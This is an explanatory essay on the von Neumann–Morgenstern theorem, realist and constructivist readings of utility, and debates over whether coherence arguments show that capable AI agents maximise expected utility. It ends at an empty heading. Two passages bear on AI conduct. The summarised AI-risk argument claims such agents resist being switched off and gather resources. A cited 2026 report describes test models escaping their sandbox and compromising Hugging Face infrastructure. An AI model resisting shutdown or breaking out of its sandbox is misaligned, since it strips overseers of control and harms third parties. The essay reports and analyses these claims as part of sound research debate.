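# Constructivism and realism about utility, and whether AI agents have utility functions

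## What is a utility function, and what does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem prove?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how a rational agent would choose, when the results may be uncertain. Its central tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. According to the standard theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and investors, philosophers use them to work out what rationality requires, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to describe advanced AI systems.

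Most of the mathematics of utility functions is settled, but there is still disagreement about what the numbers they assign to options stand for. On one view the numbers only summarise which options the agent prefers, while on the other they measure something in the agent's psychology that helps to produce those preferences. The philosopher James Dreier complained in *Rational preference* (1996) that decision theory has plenty of theorems but no agreed interpretation, and he identified "utility" and "preference" as the problematic words. Much of the disagreement stems from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

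### Preferences and lotteries

An agent's preference relation specifies, for every pair of options, which one the agent prefers or whether it is indifferent between them. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B.

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options have no gaps or cycles, we can easily represent them with numbers by giving higher numbers to the options it prefers more. Any numbers in the right order will do, so 1, 2, 3 is as good as 1, 2, 1000. Decision theorists call such utilities ordinal, and their averages can't be used to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. One gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the other an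 even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

Utility numbers can be averaged meaningfully only if the record of an agent's preferences includes preferences between gambles, called lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, {0.7 A, 0.3 C} is a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The prizes can themselves be lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize.

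Lotteries need not involve tickets. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Suppose the year has utility 200 if the boat is sound and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has utility 100. The expected utility of sailing is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so sailing wins. In general, for a lottery L that gives outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

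EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

In the sailing example, we started with the utilities and worked out the preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started with preferences between lotteries and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for some set of utilities to fit them all.

### The four axioms

Their answer consists of four conditions, or axioms. In the table L, M and N are any lotteries.

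| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both) | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | The agent's preferences never run in a circle. |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then {p L, (1−p) N} ∼ M for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between. |
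| Independence | For any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if {p L, (1−p) N} ≽ {p M, (1−p) N} | Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides does not change the preference. |

There is also a bookkeeping assumption: the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances.

Each axiom looks mild, but each has critics. Whether completeness is plausible depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, since an agent that faces two options will end up with one of them. If it is a judgement that one option is better, an agent may have no preference between some options and not consider them equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, where it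 is doubtful that an agent must have a view.

Continuity can seem implausible when one of the outcomes is death, because it implies that a small enough chance of dying is worth taking for $10. Many people say they would never take such a chance, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Independence has had the hardest time, because many people break it and do not feel foolish when they see that they have. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version there are a hundred numbered tickets, and someone draws one at random. The first choice is between these two lotteries:

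- L₁ pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest.
- L₂ pays $2,400 on every ticket.

The second choice, between L₃ and L₄, is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing in either lottery. Many people choose the safe L₂ over L₁, but then choose L₃, which has the bigger prize, over L₄. No utilities fit both choices, because once the common terms cancel, the first choice requires 0.34 u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

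### The theorem and a worked example

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). This is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising the expectation of some utility function. They also proved that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that another function v fits the same preferences if and only if v = au + b for some positive number a and some number b.

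Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. This much gives only an order. Now vary the chances in a lottery between A and C until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and B for certain, and suppose this happens at a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Two numbers are free choices, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The third is then forced. Since the agent is indifferent, B must have the same expected utility as the lottery:

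u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The proof for any finite number of outcomes generalizes this procedure. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that lottery. By independence, we can then replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery. Multiplying out the chances leaves a single lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Its chance of the best outcome is the expected utility of the original lottery, and by independence again, the agent prefers whichever option makes that chance greater.

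The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, A, B and C get 120, 90 and 20. The lottery that matched B still matches it, because 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. Every other comparison also stays the same, because the change multiplies every expected utility by 100 and adds 20, which preserves their order.

Squaring the numbers, by contrast, preserves the order of A, B and C but changes some choices between lotteries. The squares of 1, 0.7 and 0 are 1, 0.49 and 0, so A still comes first and C last. Given a choice between B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, the original agent takes B, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. An agent that maximises the expectation of the squared numbers takes the lottery, because 0.6 is more than 0.49. The two agents choose differently between B and any lottery over A and C in which the chance of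 A is between 49% and 70%.

| | A | B | C | {0.6 A, 0.4 C} | B or the lottery? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| 100u + 20 | 120 | 90 | 20 | 80 | B |
| u² | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.6 | the lottery |

The squared numbers can also describe the original agent if the rule changes, so that the agent maximises the expected square root of the number. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed this out in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes in *Lessons from economics*. Arrow concluded that the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is a particularly convenient one for stating how the agent behaves. The scale is unique only given the rule "maximise the expected value".

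With that rule in place, the preferences determine the ratios between differences in utility. In the example, the ratio of the difference between C and B to the difference between B and A is 7 to 3, whether C, B and A have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 or 20, 90 and 120. The preferences do not determine a zero point or a unit. A has six times the utility of C on the second scale, but that ratio is meaningless because C has a utility of zero on the first. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, compares utilities in this respect to temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The numbers also do not allow comparisons between agents. Two people could have exactly the same preferences over every lottery even if the outcomes ranged from torment to bliss for one and from poor to slightly less poor for the other.

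### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns only the pattern of an agent's preferences, and it holds whatever produces that pattern. Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that the theorem lets an observer work out an agent's entire utility function from her choices between pairs of options, even when the function is "opaque to her".

Two agents could have the preferences in the worked example but choose in different ways. One feels a pull of some strength towards each outcome, weights each pull by the chance of getting that outcome, and chooses the option with the greatest total. The other follows a rule that treats every chance of B as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then chooses the option with the greater overall chance of A. They always make the same choices, so the same u describes both, even though nothing in the second agent resembles a strength of desire for B. An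 agent that satisfies the axioms could therefore be of either sort.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose mathematical expectation it is legitimate to take. They treated whether any real agent meets the axioms as a separate question, and people who choose as Allais described violate the axioms.

### From pleasure to choice

The word "utility" used to refer to how people feel. For the utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, it meant pleasure and the absence of pain. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli derived how gamblers should choose from the satisfaction that money brings them. He proposed that they should maximise expected utility rather than expected money, because an extra coin brings less satisfaction to a rich person than to a poor one. The economists who founded the modern theory of consumer choice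 in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons, also thought of utility as a quantity of feeling.

By the early twentieth century, economists were embarrassed that feelings are hard to observe. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* describes two ways they retreated from relying on feelings. In the 1930s and 1940s they gave up measuring pleasure and kept only the consumer's ranking of goods from worse to better. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further with what came to be called revealed preference theory, which originally aimed to do without mental states altogether and require only that choices be consistent. In this theory, an agent who chooses A when B is available reveals a preference for A over B. A utility function can then hardly be more than a compact summary of choices, because the theory contains nothing else for it to summarise. These changes perhaps added less rigour than they seemed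 to, since according to Hands, economists never agreed on what the observable content of any of these theories was.

The 1944 theorem brought back utilities with meaningful differences between them, this time derived from preferences over lotteries. The old word "utility" stayed in use, and Broome argues that it has misled people ever since. Utility in the modern sense need not measure how well a person's life is going. Suppose each hour of some activity does a person the same amount of good, and she prefers one hour for certain to an even chance of two hours or none. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must then rise more over the first hour than over the second, although both hours do her equal good.

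Few people now think that a utility function measures pleasure. One reason Thoma gives for rejecting that view is that a theory telling everyone to maximise their own pleasure would make genuine altruism irrational. People still disagree about whether a utility function measures anything psychological at all. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically think that it does and economists that it does not. Writers use the labels "realism" and "constructivism" slightly differently. Buchak, who traces the word "constructivism" to Dreier, applies it to any view on which preferences define utility, even if utility is also something real in the mind. The definitions below follow Thoma, who counts the view that utility is strength of desire as realist.

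Constructivism is the view that preferences are more basic than utilities, and that a utility function only describes those preferences. For a constructivist, the 0.7 in the worked example represents the agent's indifference between B and the lottery, and does not measure any further fact about the agent. On this view, an agent whose preferences break the axioms has no utilities.

Realism is the view that utilities measure a psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, that helps cause preferences and is not reducible to them. For a realist, the agent is indifferent between B and the lottery partly because of how strongly it wants A, B and C. On this view, 0.7 is an estimate of where its desire for B lies between its desires for A and C, and the estimate could be wrong.

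## Do utilities only describe preferences, or help to cause them?

### The constructivist case

Decision theory is often summarised as the advice to maximise expected utility. If utilities only summarise preferences, this advice is strange, because no agent with a utility function could fail to follow it. Numbers count as an agent's utilities only if it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Dreier therefore concludes in *Rational preference* that rationality requires an agent's preferences to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms, and that an agent whose preferences obey them automatically maximises expected utility.

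Buchak distinguishes two readings of the advice to maximise expected utility. On the first, an agent should take the utility function it already has and maximise that function's expected value, which assumes that the agent could act against its own utilities. On the second, the agent should have preferences that can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Only the second reading is equivalent to obeying the axioms, and it is the only one available to a constructivist.

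This suited Dreier, who was sympathetic to David Hume's view that reason does not determine what people should want. The axioms don't rule out any particular want either. Someone who would rather own a rare bottle cap than live to eighty can satisfy all four, as long as the rest of their preferences are consistent.

Constructivism also has the advantage of giving utilities an exact meaning without assuming a hidden quantity. If two observers disagree about whether an agent's utility for B is 0.6 or 0.7, on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, they can find out by offering the agent choices between B and lotteries over A and C. If utility were instead a strength of desire, the observers could agree about every choice the agent would ever make and still disagree about its utilities.

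A constructivist about utility can accept that preferences are in the mind. Moscati's review *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021) contrasts the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who define preferences by choices, with the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who takes them to be judgements. Both accounts are compatible with constructivism, which only denies that there is a further quantity behind the preferences.

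Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, contrasts Bernoulli's theory, in which a gambler uses utilities to work out which gamble to take, with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, in which the agent ranks the gambles and takes the top one. Their utility function plays no part in the decision, and it need not have the same shape as Bernoulli's.

### The cash machine and Sherlock Holmes

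Realists object that a description can fit an agent perfectly and still be false of it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never gets tired, but this does not make it one. Similarly, being able to represent an agent as maximising expected utility does not show that it has those utilities.

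Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who at first genuinely maximises expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now badly wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to bring that about, yet he still prefers, and chooses, to keep her safe. The theorem therefore assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

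The theorem doesn't rule this out. Ruling it out requires a further claim about how minds work, that anyone who acquired Moriarty's desires would also acquire his preferences. That may be true, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that any such claim is either an unsupported empirical claim or an uninteresting stipulation.

The evidence is against the strongest empirical claim, that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and the resulting numbers measure their desires. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, and researchers have found many violations of the axioms in experiments, including the Allais choices. A weaker claim is that the theory is roughly right, but Meacham and Weisberg cite several equally abstract theories that predict human choices better.

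The weakest claim is that the numbers would measure people's desires if their preferences satisfied the axioms. No evidence contradicts this, but only because psychologists have no such people to study. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. Perfect utilitarians might have none, or they might have bodily desires and the willpower to resist them.

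The alternative is to define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns, which Meacham and Weisberg write as "utility*". The link between the theorem and the agent then holds by definition, but it is unclear why anyone interested in desire should care about utility*. Most people have no utilities*, because they violate the axioms. The advice to maximise expected utility* is also useless, since anyone it applies to already follows it.

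Meacham and Weisberg add the case of Jones, who wants above all to drink the single malt in front of him but prefers to pour it down the sink. Jones breaks no rule of expected utility theory if his other preferences match those of a puritan who maximises expected utility.

A constructivist can accept the definition and still find it interesting. On this view, Holmes kept his utilities after the blow because he kept his preferences, and whatever he caught from Moriarty was something else. The constructivist also claims only that describing the cash machine as a teller predicts what it will do, not that it is one. Economists have long defended utility theory in these terms. Moscati quotes Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1948 that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". Thoma, whose defence he also discusses, argues that treating the psychology as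 a black box spares decision theory from commitments about processes that nobody understands well. Moscati agrees, but objects that she does not consider the disadvantages of this approach.

Meacham and Weisberg reject the "as if" defence. They argue that if the aim is only to show that people should act as if they maximised expected utility, the theorem adds nothing, because the argument already assumed that people should obey the axioms. I think the constructivist should grant this.

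The theorem still has a practical use, because a few indifferences are enough to fix the utilities, which then predict choices between any number of other lotteries. But constructivists cannot use expected utility to explain why Holmes chose an option, because saying that it had more expected utility would only mean that he preferred it.

Okasha concludes that the realist reading of decision theory is better for describing how people behave, but that the constructivist reading is indispensable when the theory is used to prescribe how they ought to behave. The realist reading suits description if good descriptions should identify causes. For prescription, if utilities are strengths of desire, a defender of the theory has to show why a rational agent must maximise expected utility instead of, say, giving extra weight to bad outcomes. If utilities are derived from preferences, it is enough to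 defend the axioms.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even psychological explanation goes better if we first read preferences as behaviour and then infer deeper desires from the pattern. By contrast, Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives norms for choice from them. It starts from the principle that an agent should prefer an option that is better whatever happens, then adds conditions under which the agent should be indifferent.

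### Different numbers for the same choices

Realists have their own problem, which philosophers have mostly discussed in debates about degrees of belief. The VNM theorem takes the chances as given, but later theorems derive the agent's own probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. Realists take these probabilities to measure how confident the agent is.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that other numbers do just as well. Take an agent's probabilities p and replace each one with b = 9p + 1, so that impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. These numbers break the laws of probability. If rain has a probability of 0.5, rain and no rain get 5.5 each, which adds up to 11, although it is certain that one or the other will happen. But we can change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities to match. Instead of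 multiplying each utility u by p, multiply it by b and then subtract u:

bu − u = (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu

Every option's total is now nine times its expected utility, so the ranking of options is the same. So being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. Zynda thought that anyone who wants to defend probabilities with these theorems must give up realism, treat only the order of the beliefs as real, or find some other reason, such as simplicity, to prefer one representation. Meacham and Weisberg object to treating only the order as real, because it would then make no sense to say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another.

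Elliott replies that different sets of numbers can describe the same state of mind, and distinguishes three kinds of realism by how much the numbers can differ. Under numerical realism, at most one set of numbers is correct. Scalar realism allows a change of scale, so that multiplying all the probabilities by ten is like switching from metres to inches. Structural realism, which Elliott defends, also allows a change of format, as long as the rule for combining the numbers changes with it.

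We can express the same lengths in different numerical formats. Rods of 2 and 3 metres make 5 metres when laid end to end. We could instead assign each rod ten to the power of its length, which gives 100 and 1,000, and multiply to get 100,000. The rods would be the same, and the laws of physics would still hold once we had rewritten them for the new numbers. Elliott likewise treats Zynda's b as p in another format.

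Under structural realism, two representations of the same preferences can describe different minds. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5. We can lower that to 0.25, double the utility of everything that happens in the rain, and cut the utility of everything that happens in dry weather by a third without changing the agent's preferences, because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × ⅔ both equal 0.5. But the first description is of someone who thinks rain is as likely as not, and the second is of someone who thinks it's unlikely but cares more about what happens if it comes. Elliott counts these as different minds. For Elliott, two descriptions are the same only if we can translate the beliefs and utilities in one into those in the other value by value, while leaving beliefs and utilities free to vary independently.

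The problem also arises for utilities, as an invented example shows. In one description of an agent, three outcomes have utilities u of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent maximises expected utility. In the other, the same outcomes have values w of 1, 10 and 100, and the agent maximises their probability-weighted geometric mean, which is calculated by raising each value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results.

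| | Worst | Middle | Best | Even chance of worst or best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u, with expected utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| w, with the geometric mean | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1^0.5 × 100^0.5 = 10 |

Under both descriptions, the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two. The descriptions also agree about every other lottery, because each w is ten to the power of u, so the geometric mean of w is always ten to the power of the expected value of u. But the middle outcome is halfway between the other two on u, and only one eleventh of the way from the worst outcome to the best on w.

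A constructivist sees nothing to disagree about here, because "halfway" just means that the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and the coin flip, and both descriptions include that indifference.

A numerical realist about utility thinks that at most one of u and w is right, and likewise at most one of 0, 1, 2 and 20, 30, 40. Elliott notes that few decision theorists hold this view, since most accept that the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. Scalar realism about utility allows changes of zero and unit but no others. On this view u and w describe different agents, one with evenly spaced desires and one who desires the best outcome much more strongly and combines desires with chances differently. No choice between lotteries could reveal which agent we were observing, so the scalar realist needs another kind of evidence. A structural realist would say that u and w describe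 the same agent. Equal differences on u correspond to equal ratios on w, where each outcome has ten times the value of the one below.

### Choices that tell rivals apart

Other rivals agree on some choices but not all. Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but won't give up a guaranteed cup without the chance of something much better. Expected utility theory has to give both people a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first, although this seems true only of the first person.

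Buchak's alternative keeps the two reasons apart by adding a risk function r, which turns the chance of doing better into a weight. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of only 25%.

Two agents each name the sure sum they consider exactly as good as a gamble. The first maximises expected utility with u = √x, where x is the amount in dollars. The second values every dollar equally but weights a chance p by p².

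| Gamble | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 0.5 × √100 = 5, which is √25, so $25 | 0.25 × $100 = $25 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $36 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is √64, so $64 | $36 + 0.25 × $64 = $52 |

The agents agree in the first row because both value any chance p of winning a prize X, with nothing otherwise, at p²X. An observer who offered only gambles of this kind could never tell them apart. A single choice between the second gamble and a certain $58 would distinguish them, because the first agent would gamble and the second would take the money.

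The second agent also violates independence, so no VNM utility function fits its preferences. It is indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Independence requires it to remain indifferent if each option is replaced with a lottery that gives a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of $100. But the agent values the first lottery at $43.75 and the second at $56.25.

There is some reason to think that human caution is partly of this second kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich they were, must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. Plenty of people might refuse the first coin flip, but hardly anyone would refuse the second if they stood to gain $1 billion.

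Schwarz (2017), in *Localism in decision theory*, thinks that a dislike of risk is just another desire, which belongs in the utility function with the others rather than in a separate risk function. Getting nothing after turning down a sure $25 would then be a different outcome from simply getting nothing, so expected utility could fit the choices again. But if outcomes are described this finely, the axioms may no longer rule out any pattern of choices.

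If we leave the outcomes as they are, the second agent has no VNM utilities, and a constructivist who relies on the VNM theorem must say that it has no utilities at all. A constructivist could instead use another theorem, which derives a utility function and a risk function from preferences that meet weaker conditions, but the numbers would then summarise preferences under Buchak's rule. For a realist, the agent may have had definite utilities all along. It wants each dollar as much as the last, and it might be able to tell us so. Its violation of independence shows only that it does not rank gambles by their expected utility.

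## Do coherence theorems show that capable AI agents have utility functions?

An agent that breaks the independence axiom has no VNM utilities. Some AI researchers argue that a highly capable agent would not keep breaking the VNM axioms, because doing so would sometimes leave it worse off. They call this a coherence argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made one in 2008, writing that a system can represent its preferences by an expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. The best-known version is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

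### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose each preference is strong enough that the diner will pay a cent to act on it. A seller can then offer three swaps:

| Swap | Diner gives up | Diner gets | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | mushroom | pineapple | 1 cent |
| 2 | pineapple | onion | 2 cents |
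| 3 | onion | mushroom | 3 cents |

The diner now has the same pizza as before and three cents less. (In Yudkowsky's essay only the first swap costs money, but the loss has the same form.) This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. No utility function fits the diner's preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion.

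Inconsistent exchange rates can cause the same kind of loss. Another of Yudkowsky's traders, Alice, starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2.

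Yudkowsky claims only that an agent that avoids such losses acts as if it had a utility function. A hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget must spend as if a life had a consistent price, or he could save more people by reallocating the money. If he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more than $600,000, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his choices. He may never have thought of a price at all, so a constructivist could accept Yudkowsky's claim.

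Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we cannot describe an agent as maximising expected utility, some series of choices will lead it to a loss by its own preferences.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not make such choices, or at least none that humans could spot.
3. So we should expect to be able to describe a capable agent as maximising expected utility.
4. Such an agent will pursue goals effectively, which includes gathering resources and resisting attempts to switch it off.

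### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that we can't infer anything about whether an agent is goal-directed from the claim that it can be described as maximising expected utility, because every behaviour fits some utility function. He used "goal-directed" to mean, roughly, behaviour that looks goal-directed to us, in that it reliably brings about certain outcomes across varied circumstances.

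A robot that twitches left or right at random might happen to go left, right, right. Three twitches allow eight histories. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to the other seven, the robot has maximized its utility. The same method works for the diner, who may value the history in which he buys three swaps and ends up with mushroom.

Shah extends the construction to a whole policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history. The agent gets a utility of 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 where it does not. A co-author of an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that if the agent's world can end, the agent might break the policy once to survive longer and collect more utility later. Giving the agent 0 at every step after its first departure from the policy solves this problem.

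The twitching robot has no goals in any ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit it. Shah thinks it could even be intelligent, since it might predict the consequences of every action without using the predictions. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about builders, and the theorems don't imply it. Dreier noticed a similar problem in 1996. Nobody can show that a person's choices are circular, because choices made at different times are never between exactly the same options.

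Shah sees the VNM theorem as a way to describe an agent's preferences concisely. If an agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe its choices between all lotteries over ten outcomes. But the axioms allow any ten numbers, and whether an AI is dangerous depends mostly on which outcomes get high numbers.

In a later exchange, Shah conceded that the claim has content once we specify an agent's counterfactual behaviour, or what it would choose if given other options. Suppose the robot, when offered pairs of complete histories, would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No utility function would fit those choices, even one defined over histories. Shah denied that this rescues the argument for AI risk, because we cannot infer what an AI would choose in such cases from the premise that it is intelligent.

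### States or histories?

The obvious repair is to define preferences over states of the world rather than histories. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this repair in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), where he asked what it would mean for a real agent, acting over time and with imperfect information, to maximise expected utility. The VNM axioms concern hypothetical choices between known lotteries at a single moment, and we never observe such choices.

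In Ngo's example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if they care only about which city they are in, but if they care about histories, they may have enjoyed the round trip.

But some reasonable preferences are about histories. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and a snapshot of the world might not show whether they succeeded. Even if we allow only preferences over states, the traveller never returns to the same state, since they are older and remember the trip. Any behaviour is also consistent with being indifferent between all states. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, although he stood by the broad argument.

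A commenter suggested defining outcomes more coarsely, ignoring any difference that no designer or selection process is likely to care about. For example, nobody cares whether a robot twitches left-right-right or right-left-right, so those histories would count as one outcome and the robot could not prefer one to the other. I think this is the best version of the repair. Ngo replied that this approach relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments add little to those facts.

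In a 2026 comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky replied that the objection misses how the argument works in practice. He argued that if training grades an AI on later outcomes, it will penalize strategies that go in circles, which should remove strong preferences for particular histories. As evidence he mentioned Hugging Face, apparently referring to a July 2026 incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that cared about arbitrary details of its own history would have been too incoherent to do this.

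One reply divided the argument into two claims, first that the agent cares about outcomes, and second that a very competent agent of that kind will behave in worrying ways. Training may well make the first claim true, and the person replying expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that claim is a premise about training and does not follow from coherence.

The same person described a classroom stock market full of teenagers who care only about making prices show funny numbers. They would leave easy profits untouched, and no theorem shows that they shouldn't. Someone else answered that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to consistent traders. That seems right, but it concerns which traders survive when they need money to keep trading.

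Training also removes only the preferences that lower the AI's score. An agent that prefers to reach good outcomes by familiar methods might still score well.

### Conflicts inside the agent

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence still makes some behaviour more likely. An observer can invent preferences that make an agent look coherent, but the agent's own preferences may still conflict.

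Her example is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally saves $1 by agreeing that the user will come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse deal than the original. This need not be a mistake if the bot just likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these wants differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money that it wants to save, which gives it a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and rival bots without the fault may do better.

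Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. If a creature values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. She does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make the Allais choices.

This reply depends on a realist notion of preference, in which the bot's preferences exist apart from its choices and help to cause them. Otherwise there would be no conflict to resolve. Grace illustrates this with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the argument ends. A constructivist who takes preferences to be judgements could accept some of this, but not the claim that the bot's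 wants have strengths beyond what its preferences show.

Ngo objected in the comments on Grace's post that nobody has explained what these internal preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. So she still has to infer preferences from behaviour, and Shah's objection still applies.

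Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of characters in video games. Health points clearly have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but nobody knows how to define them for a real person. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a proof that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that decision, but thought a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with the most health points would go wrong.

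Ngo is right that Grace offers no independent test for preferences. But her criterion covers behaviour across many circumstances, including ones that never arise, and Shah had conceded that counterfactual behaviour gives the claim content. If a bot would give up money in one situation but protect it in nearly all others, that is a pattern we could not see in a single history of its behaviour. We still have to decide which circumstances count as similar, and Grace does not explain how in her footnote.

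Shah and Grace reached similar views. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, which requires only some drive towards something at least some of the time, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push an agent from the first towards the second, but he doubted the step from being intelligent to having goals at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise describes some pressure towards coherence in agents that are already minimally goal-directed.

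### Preferences with gaps

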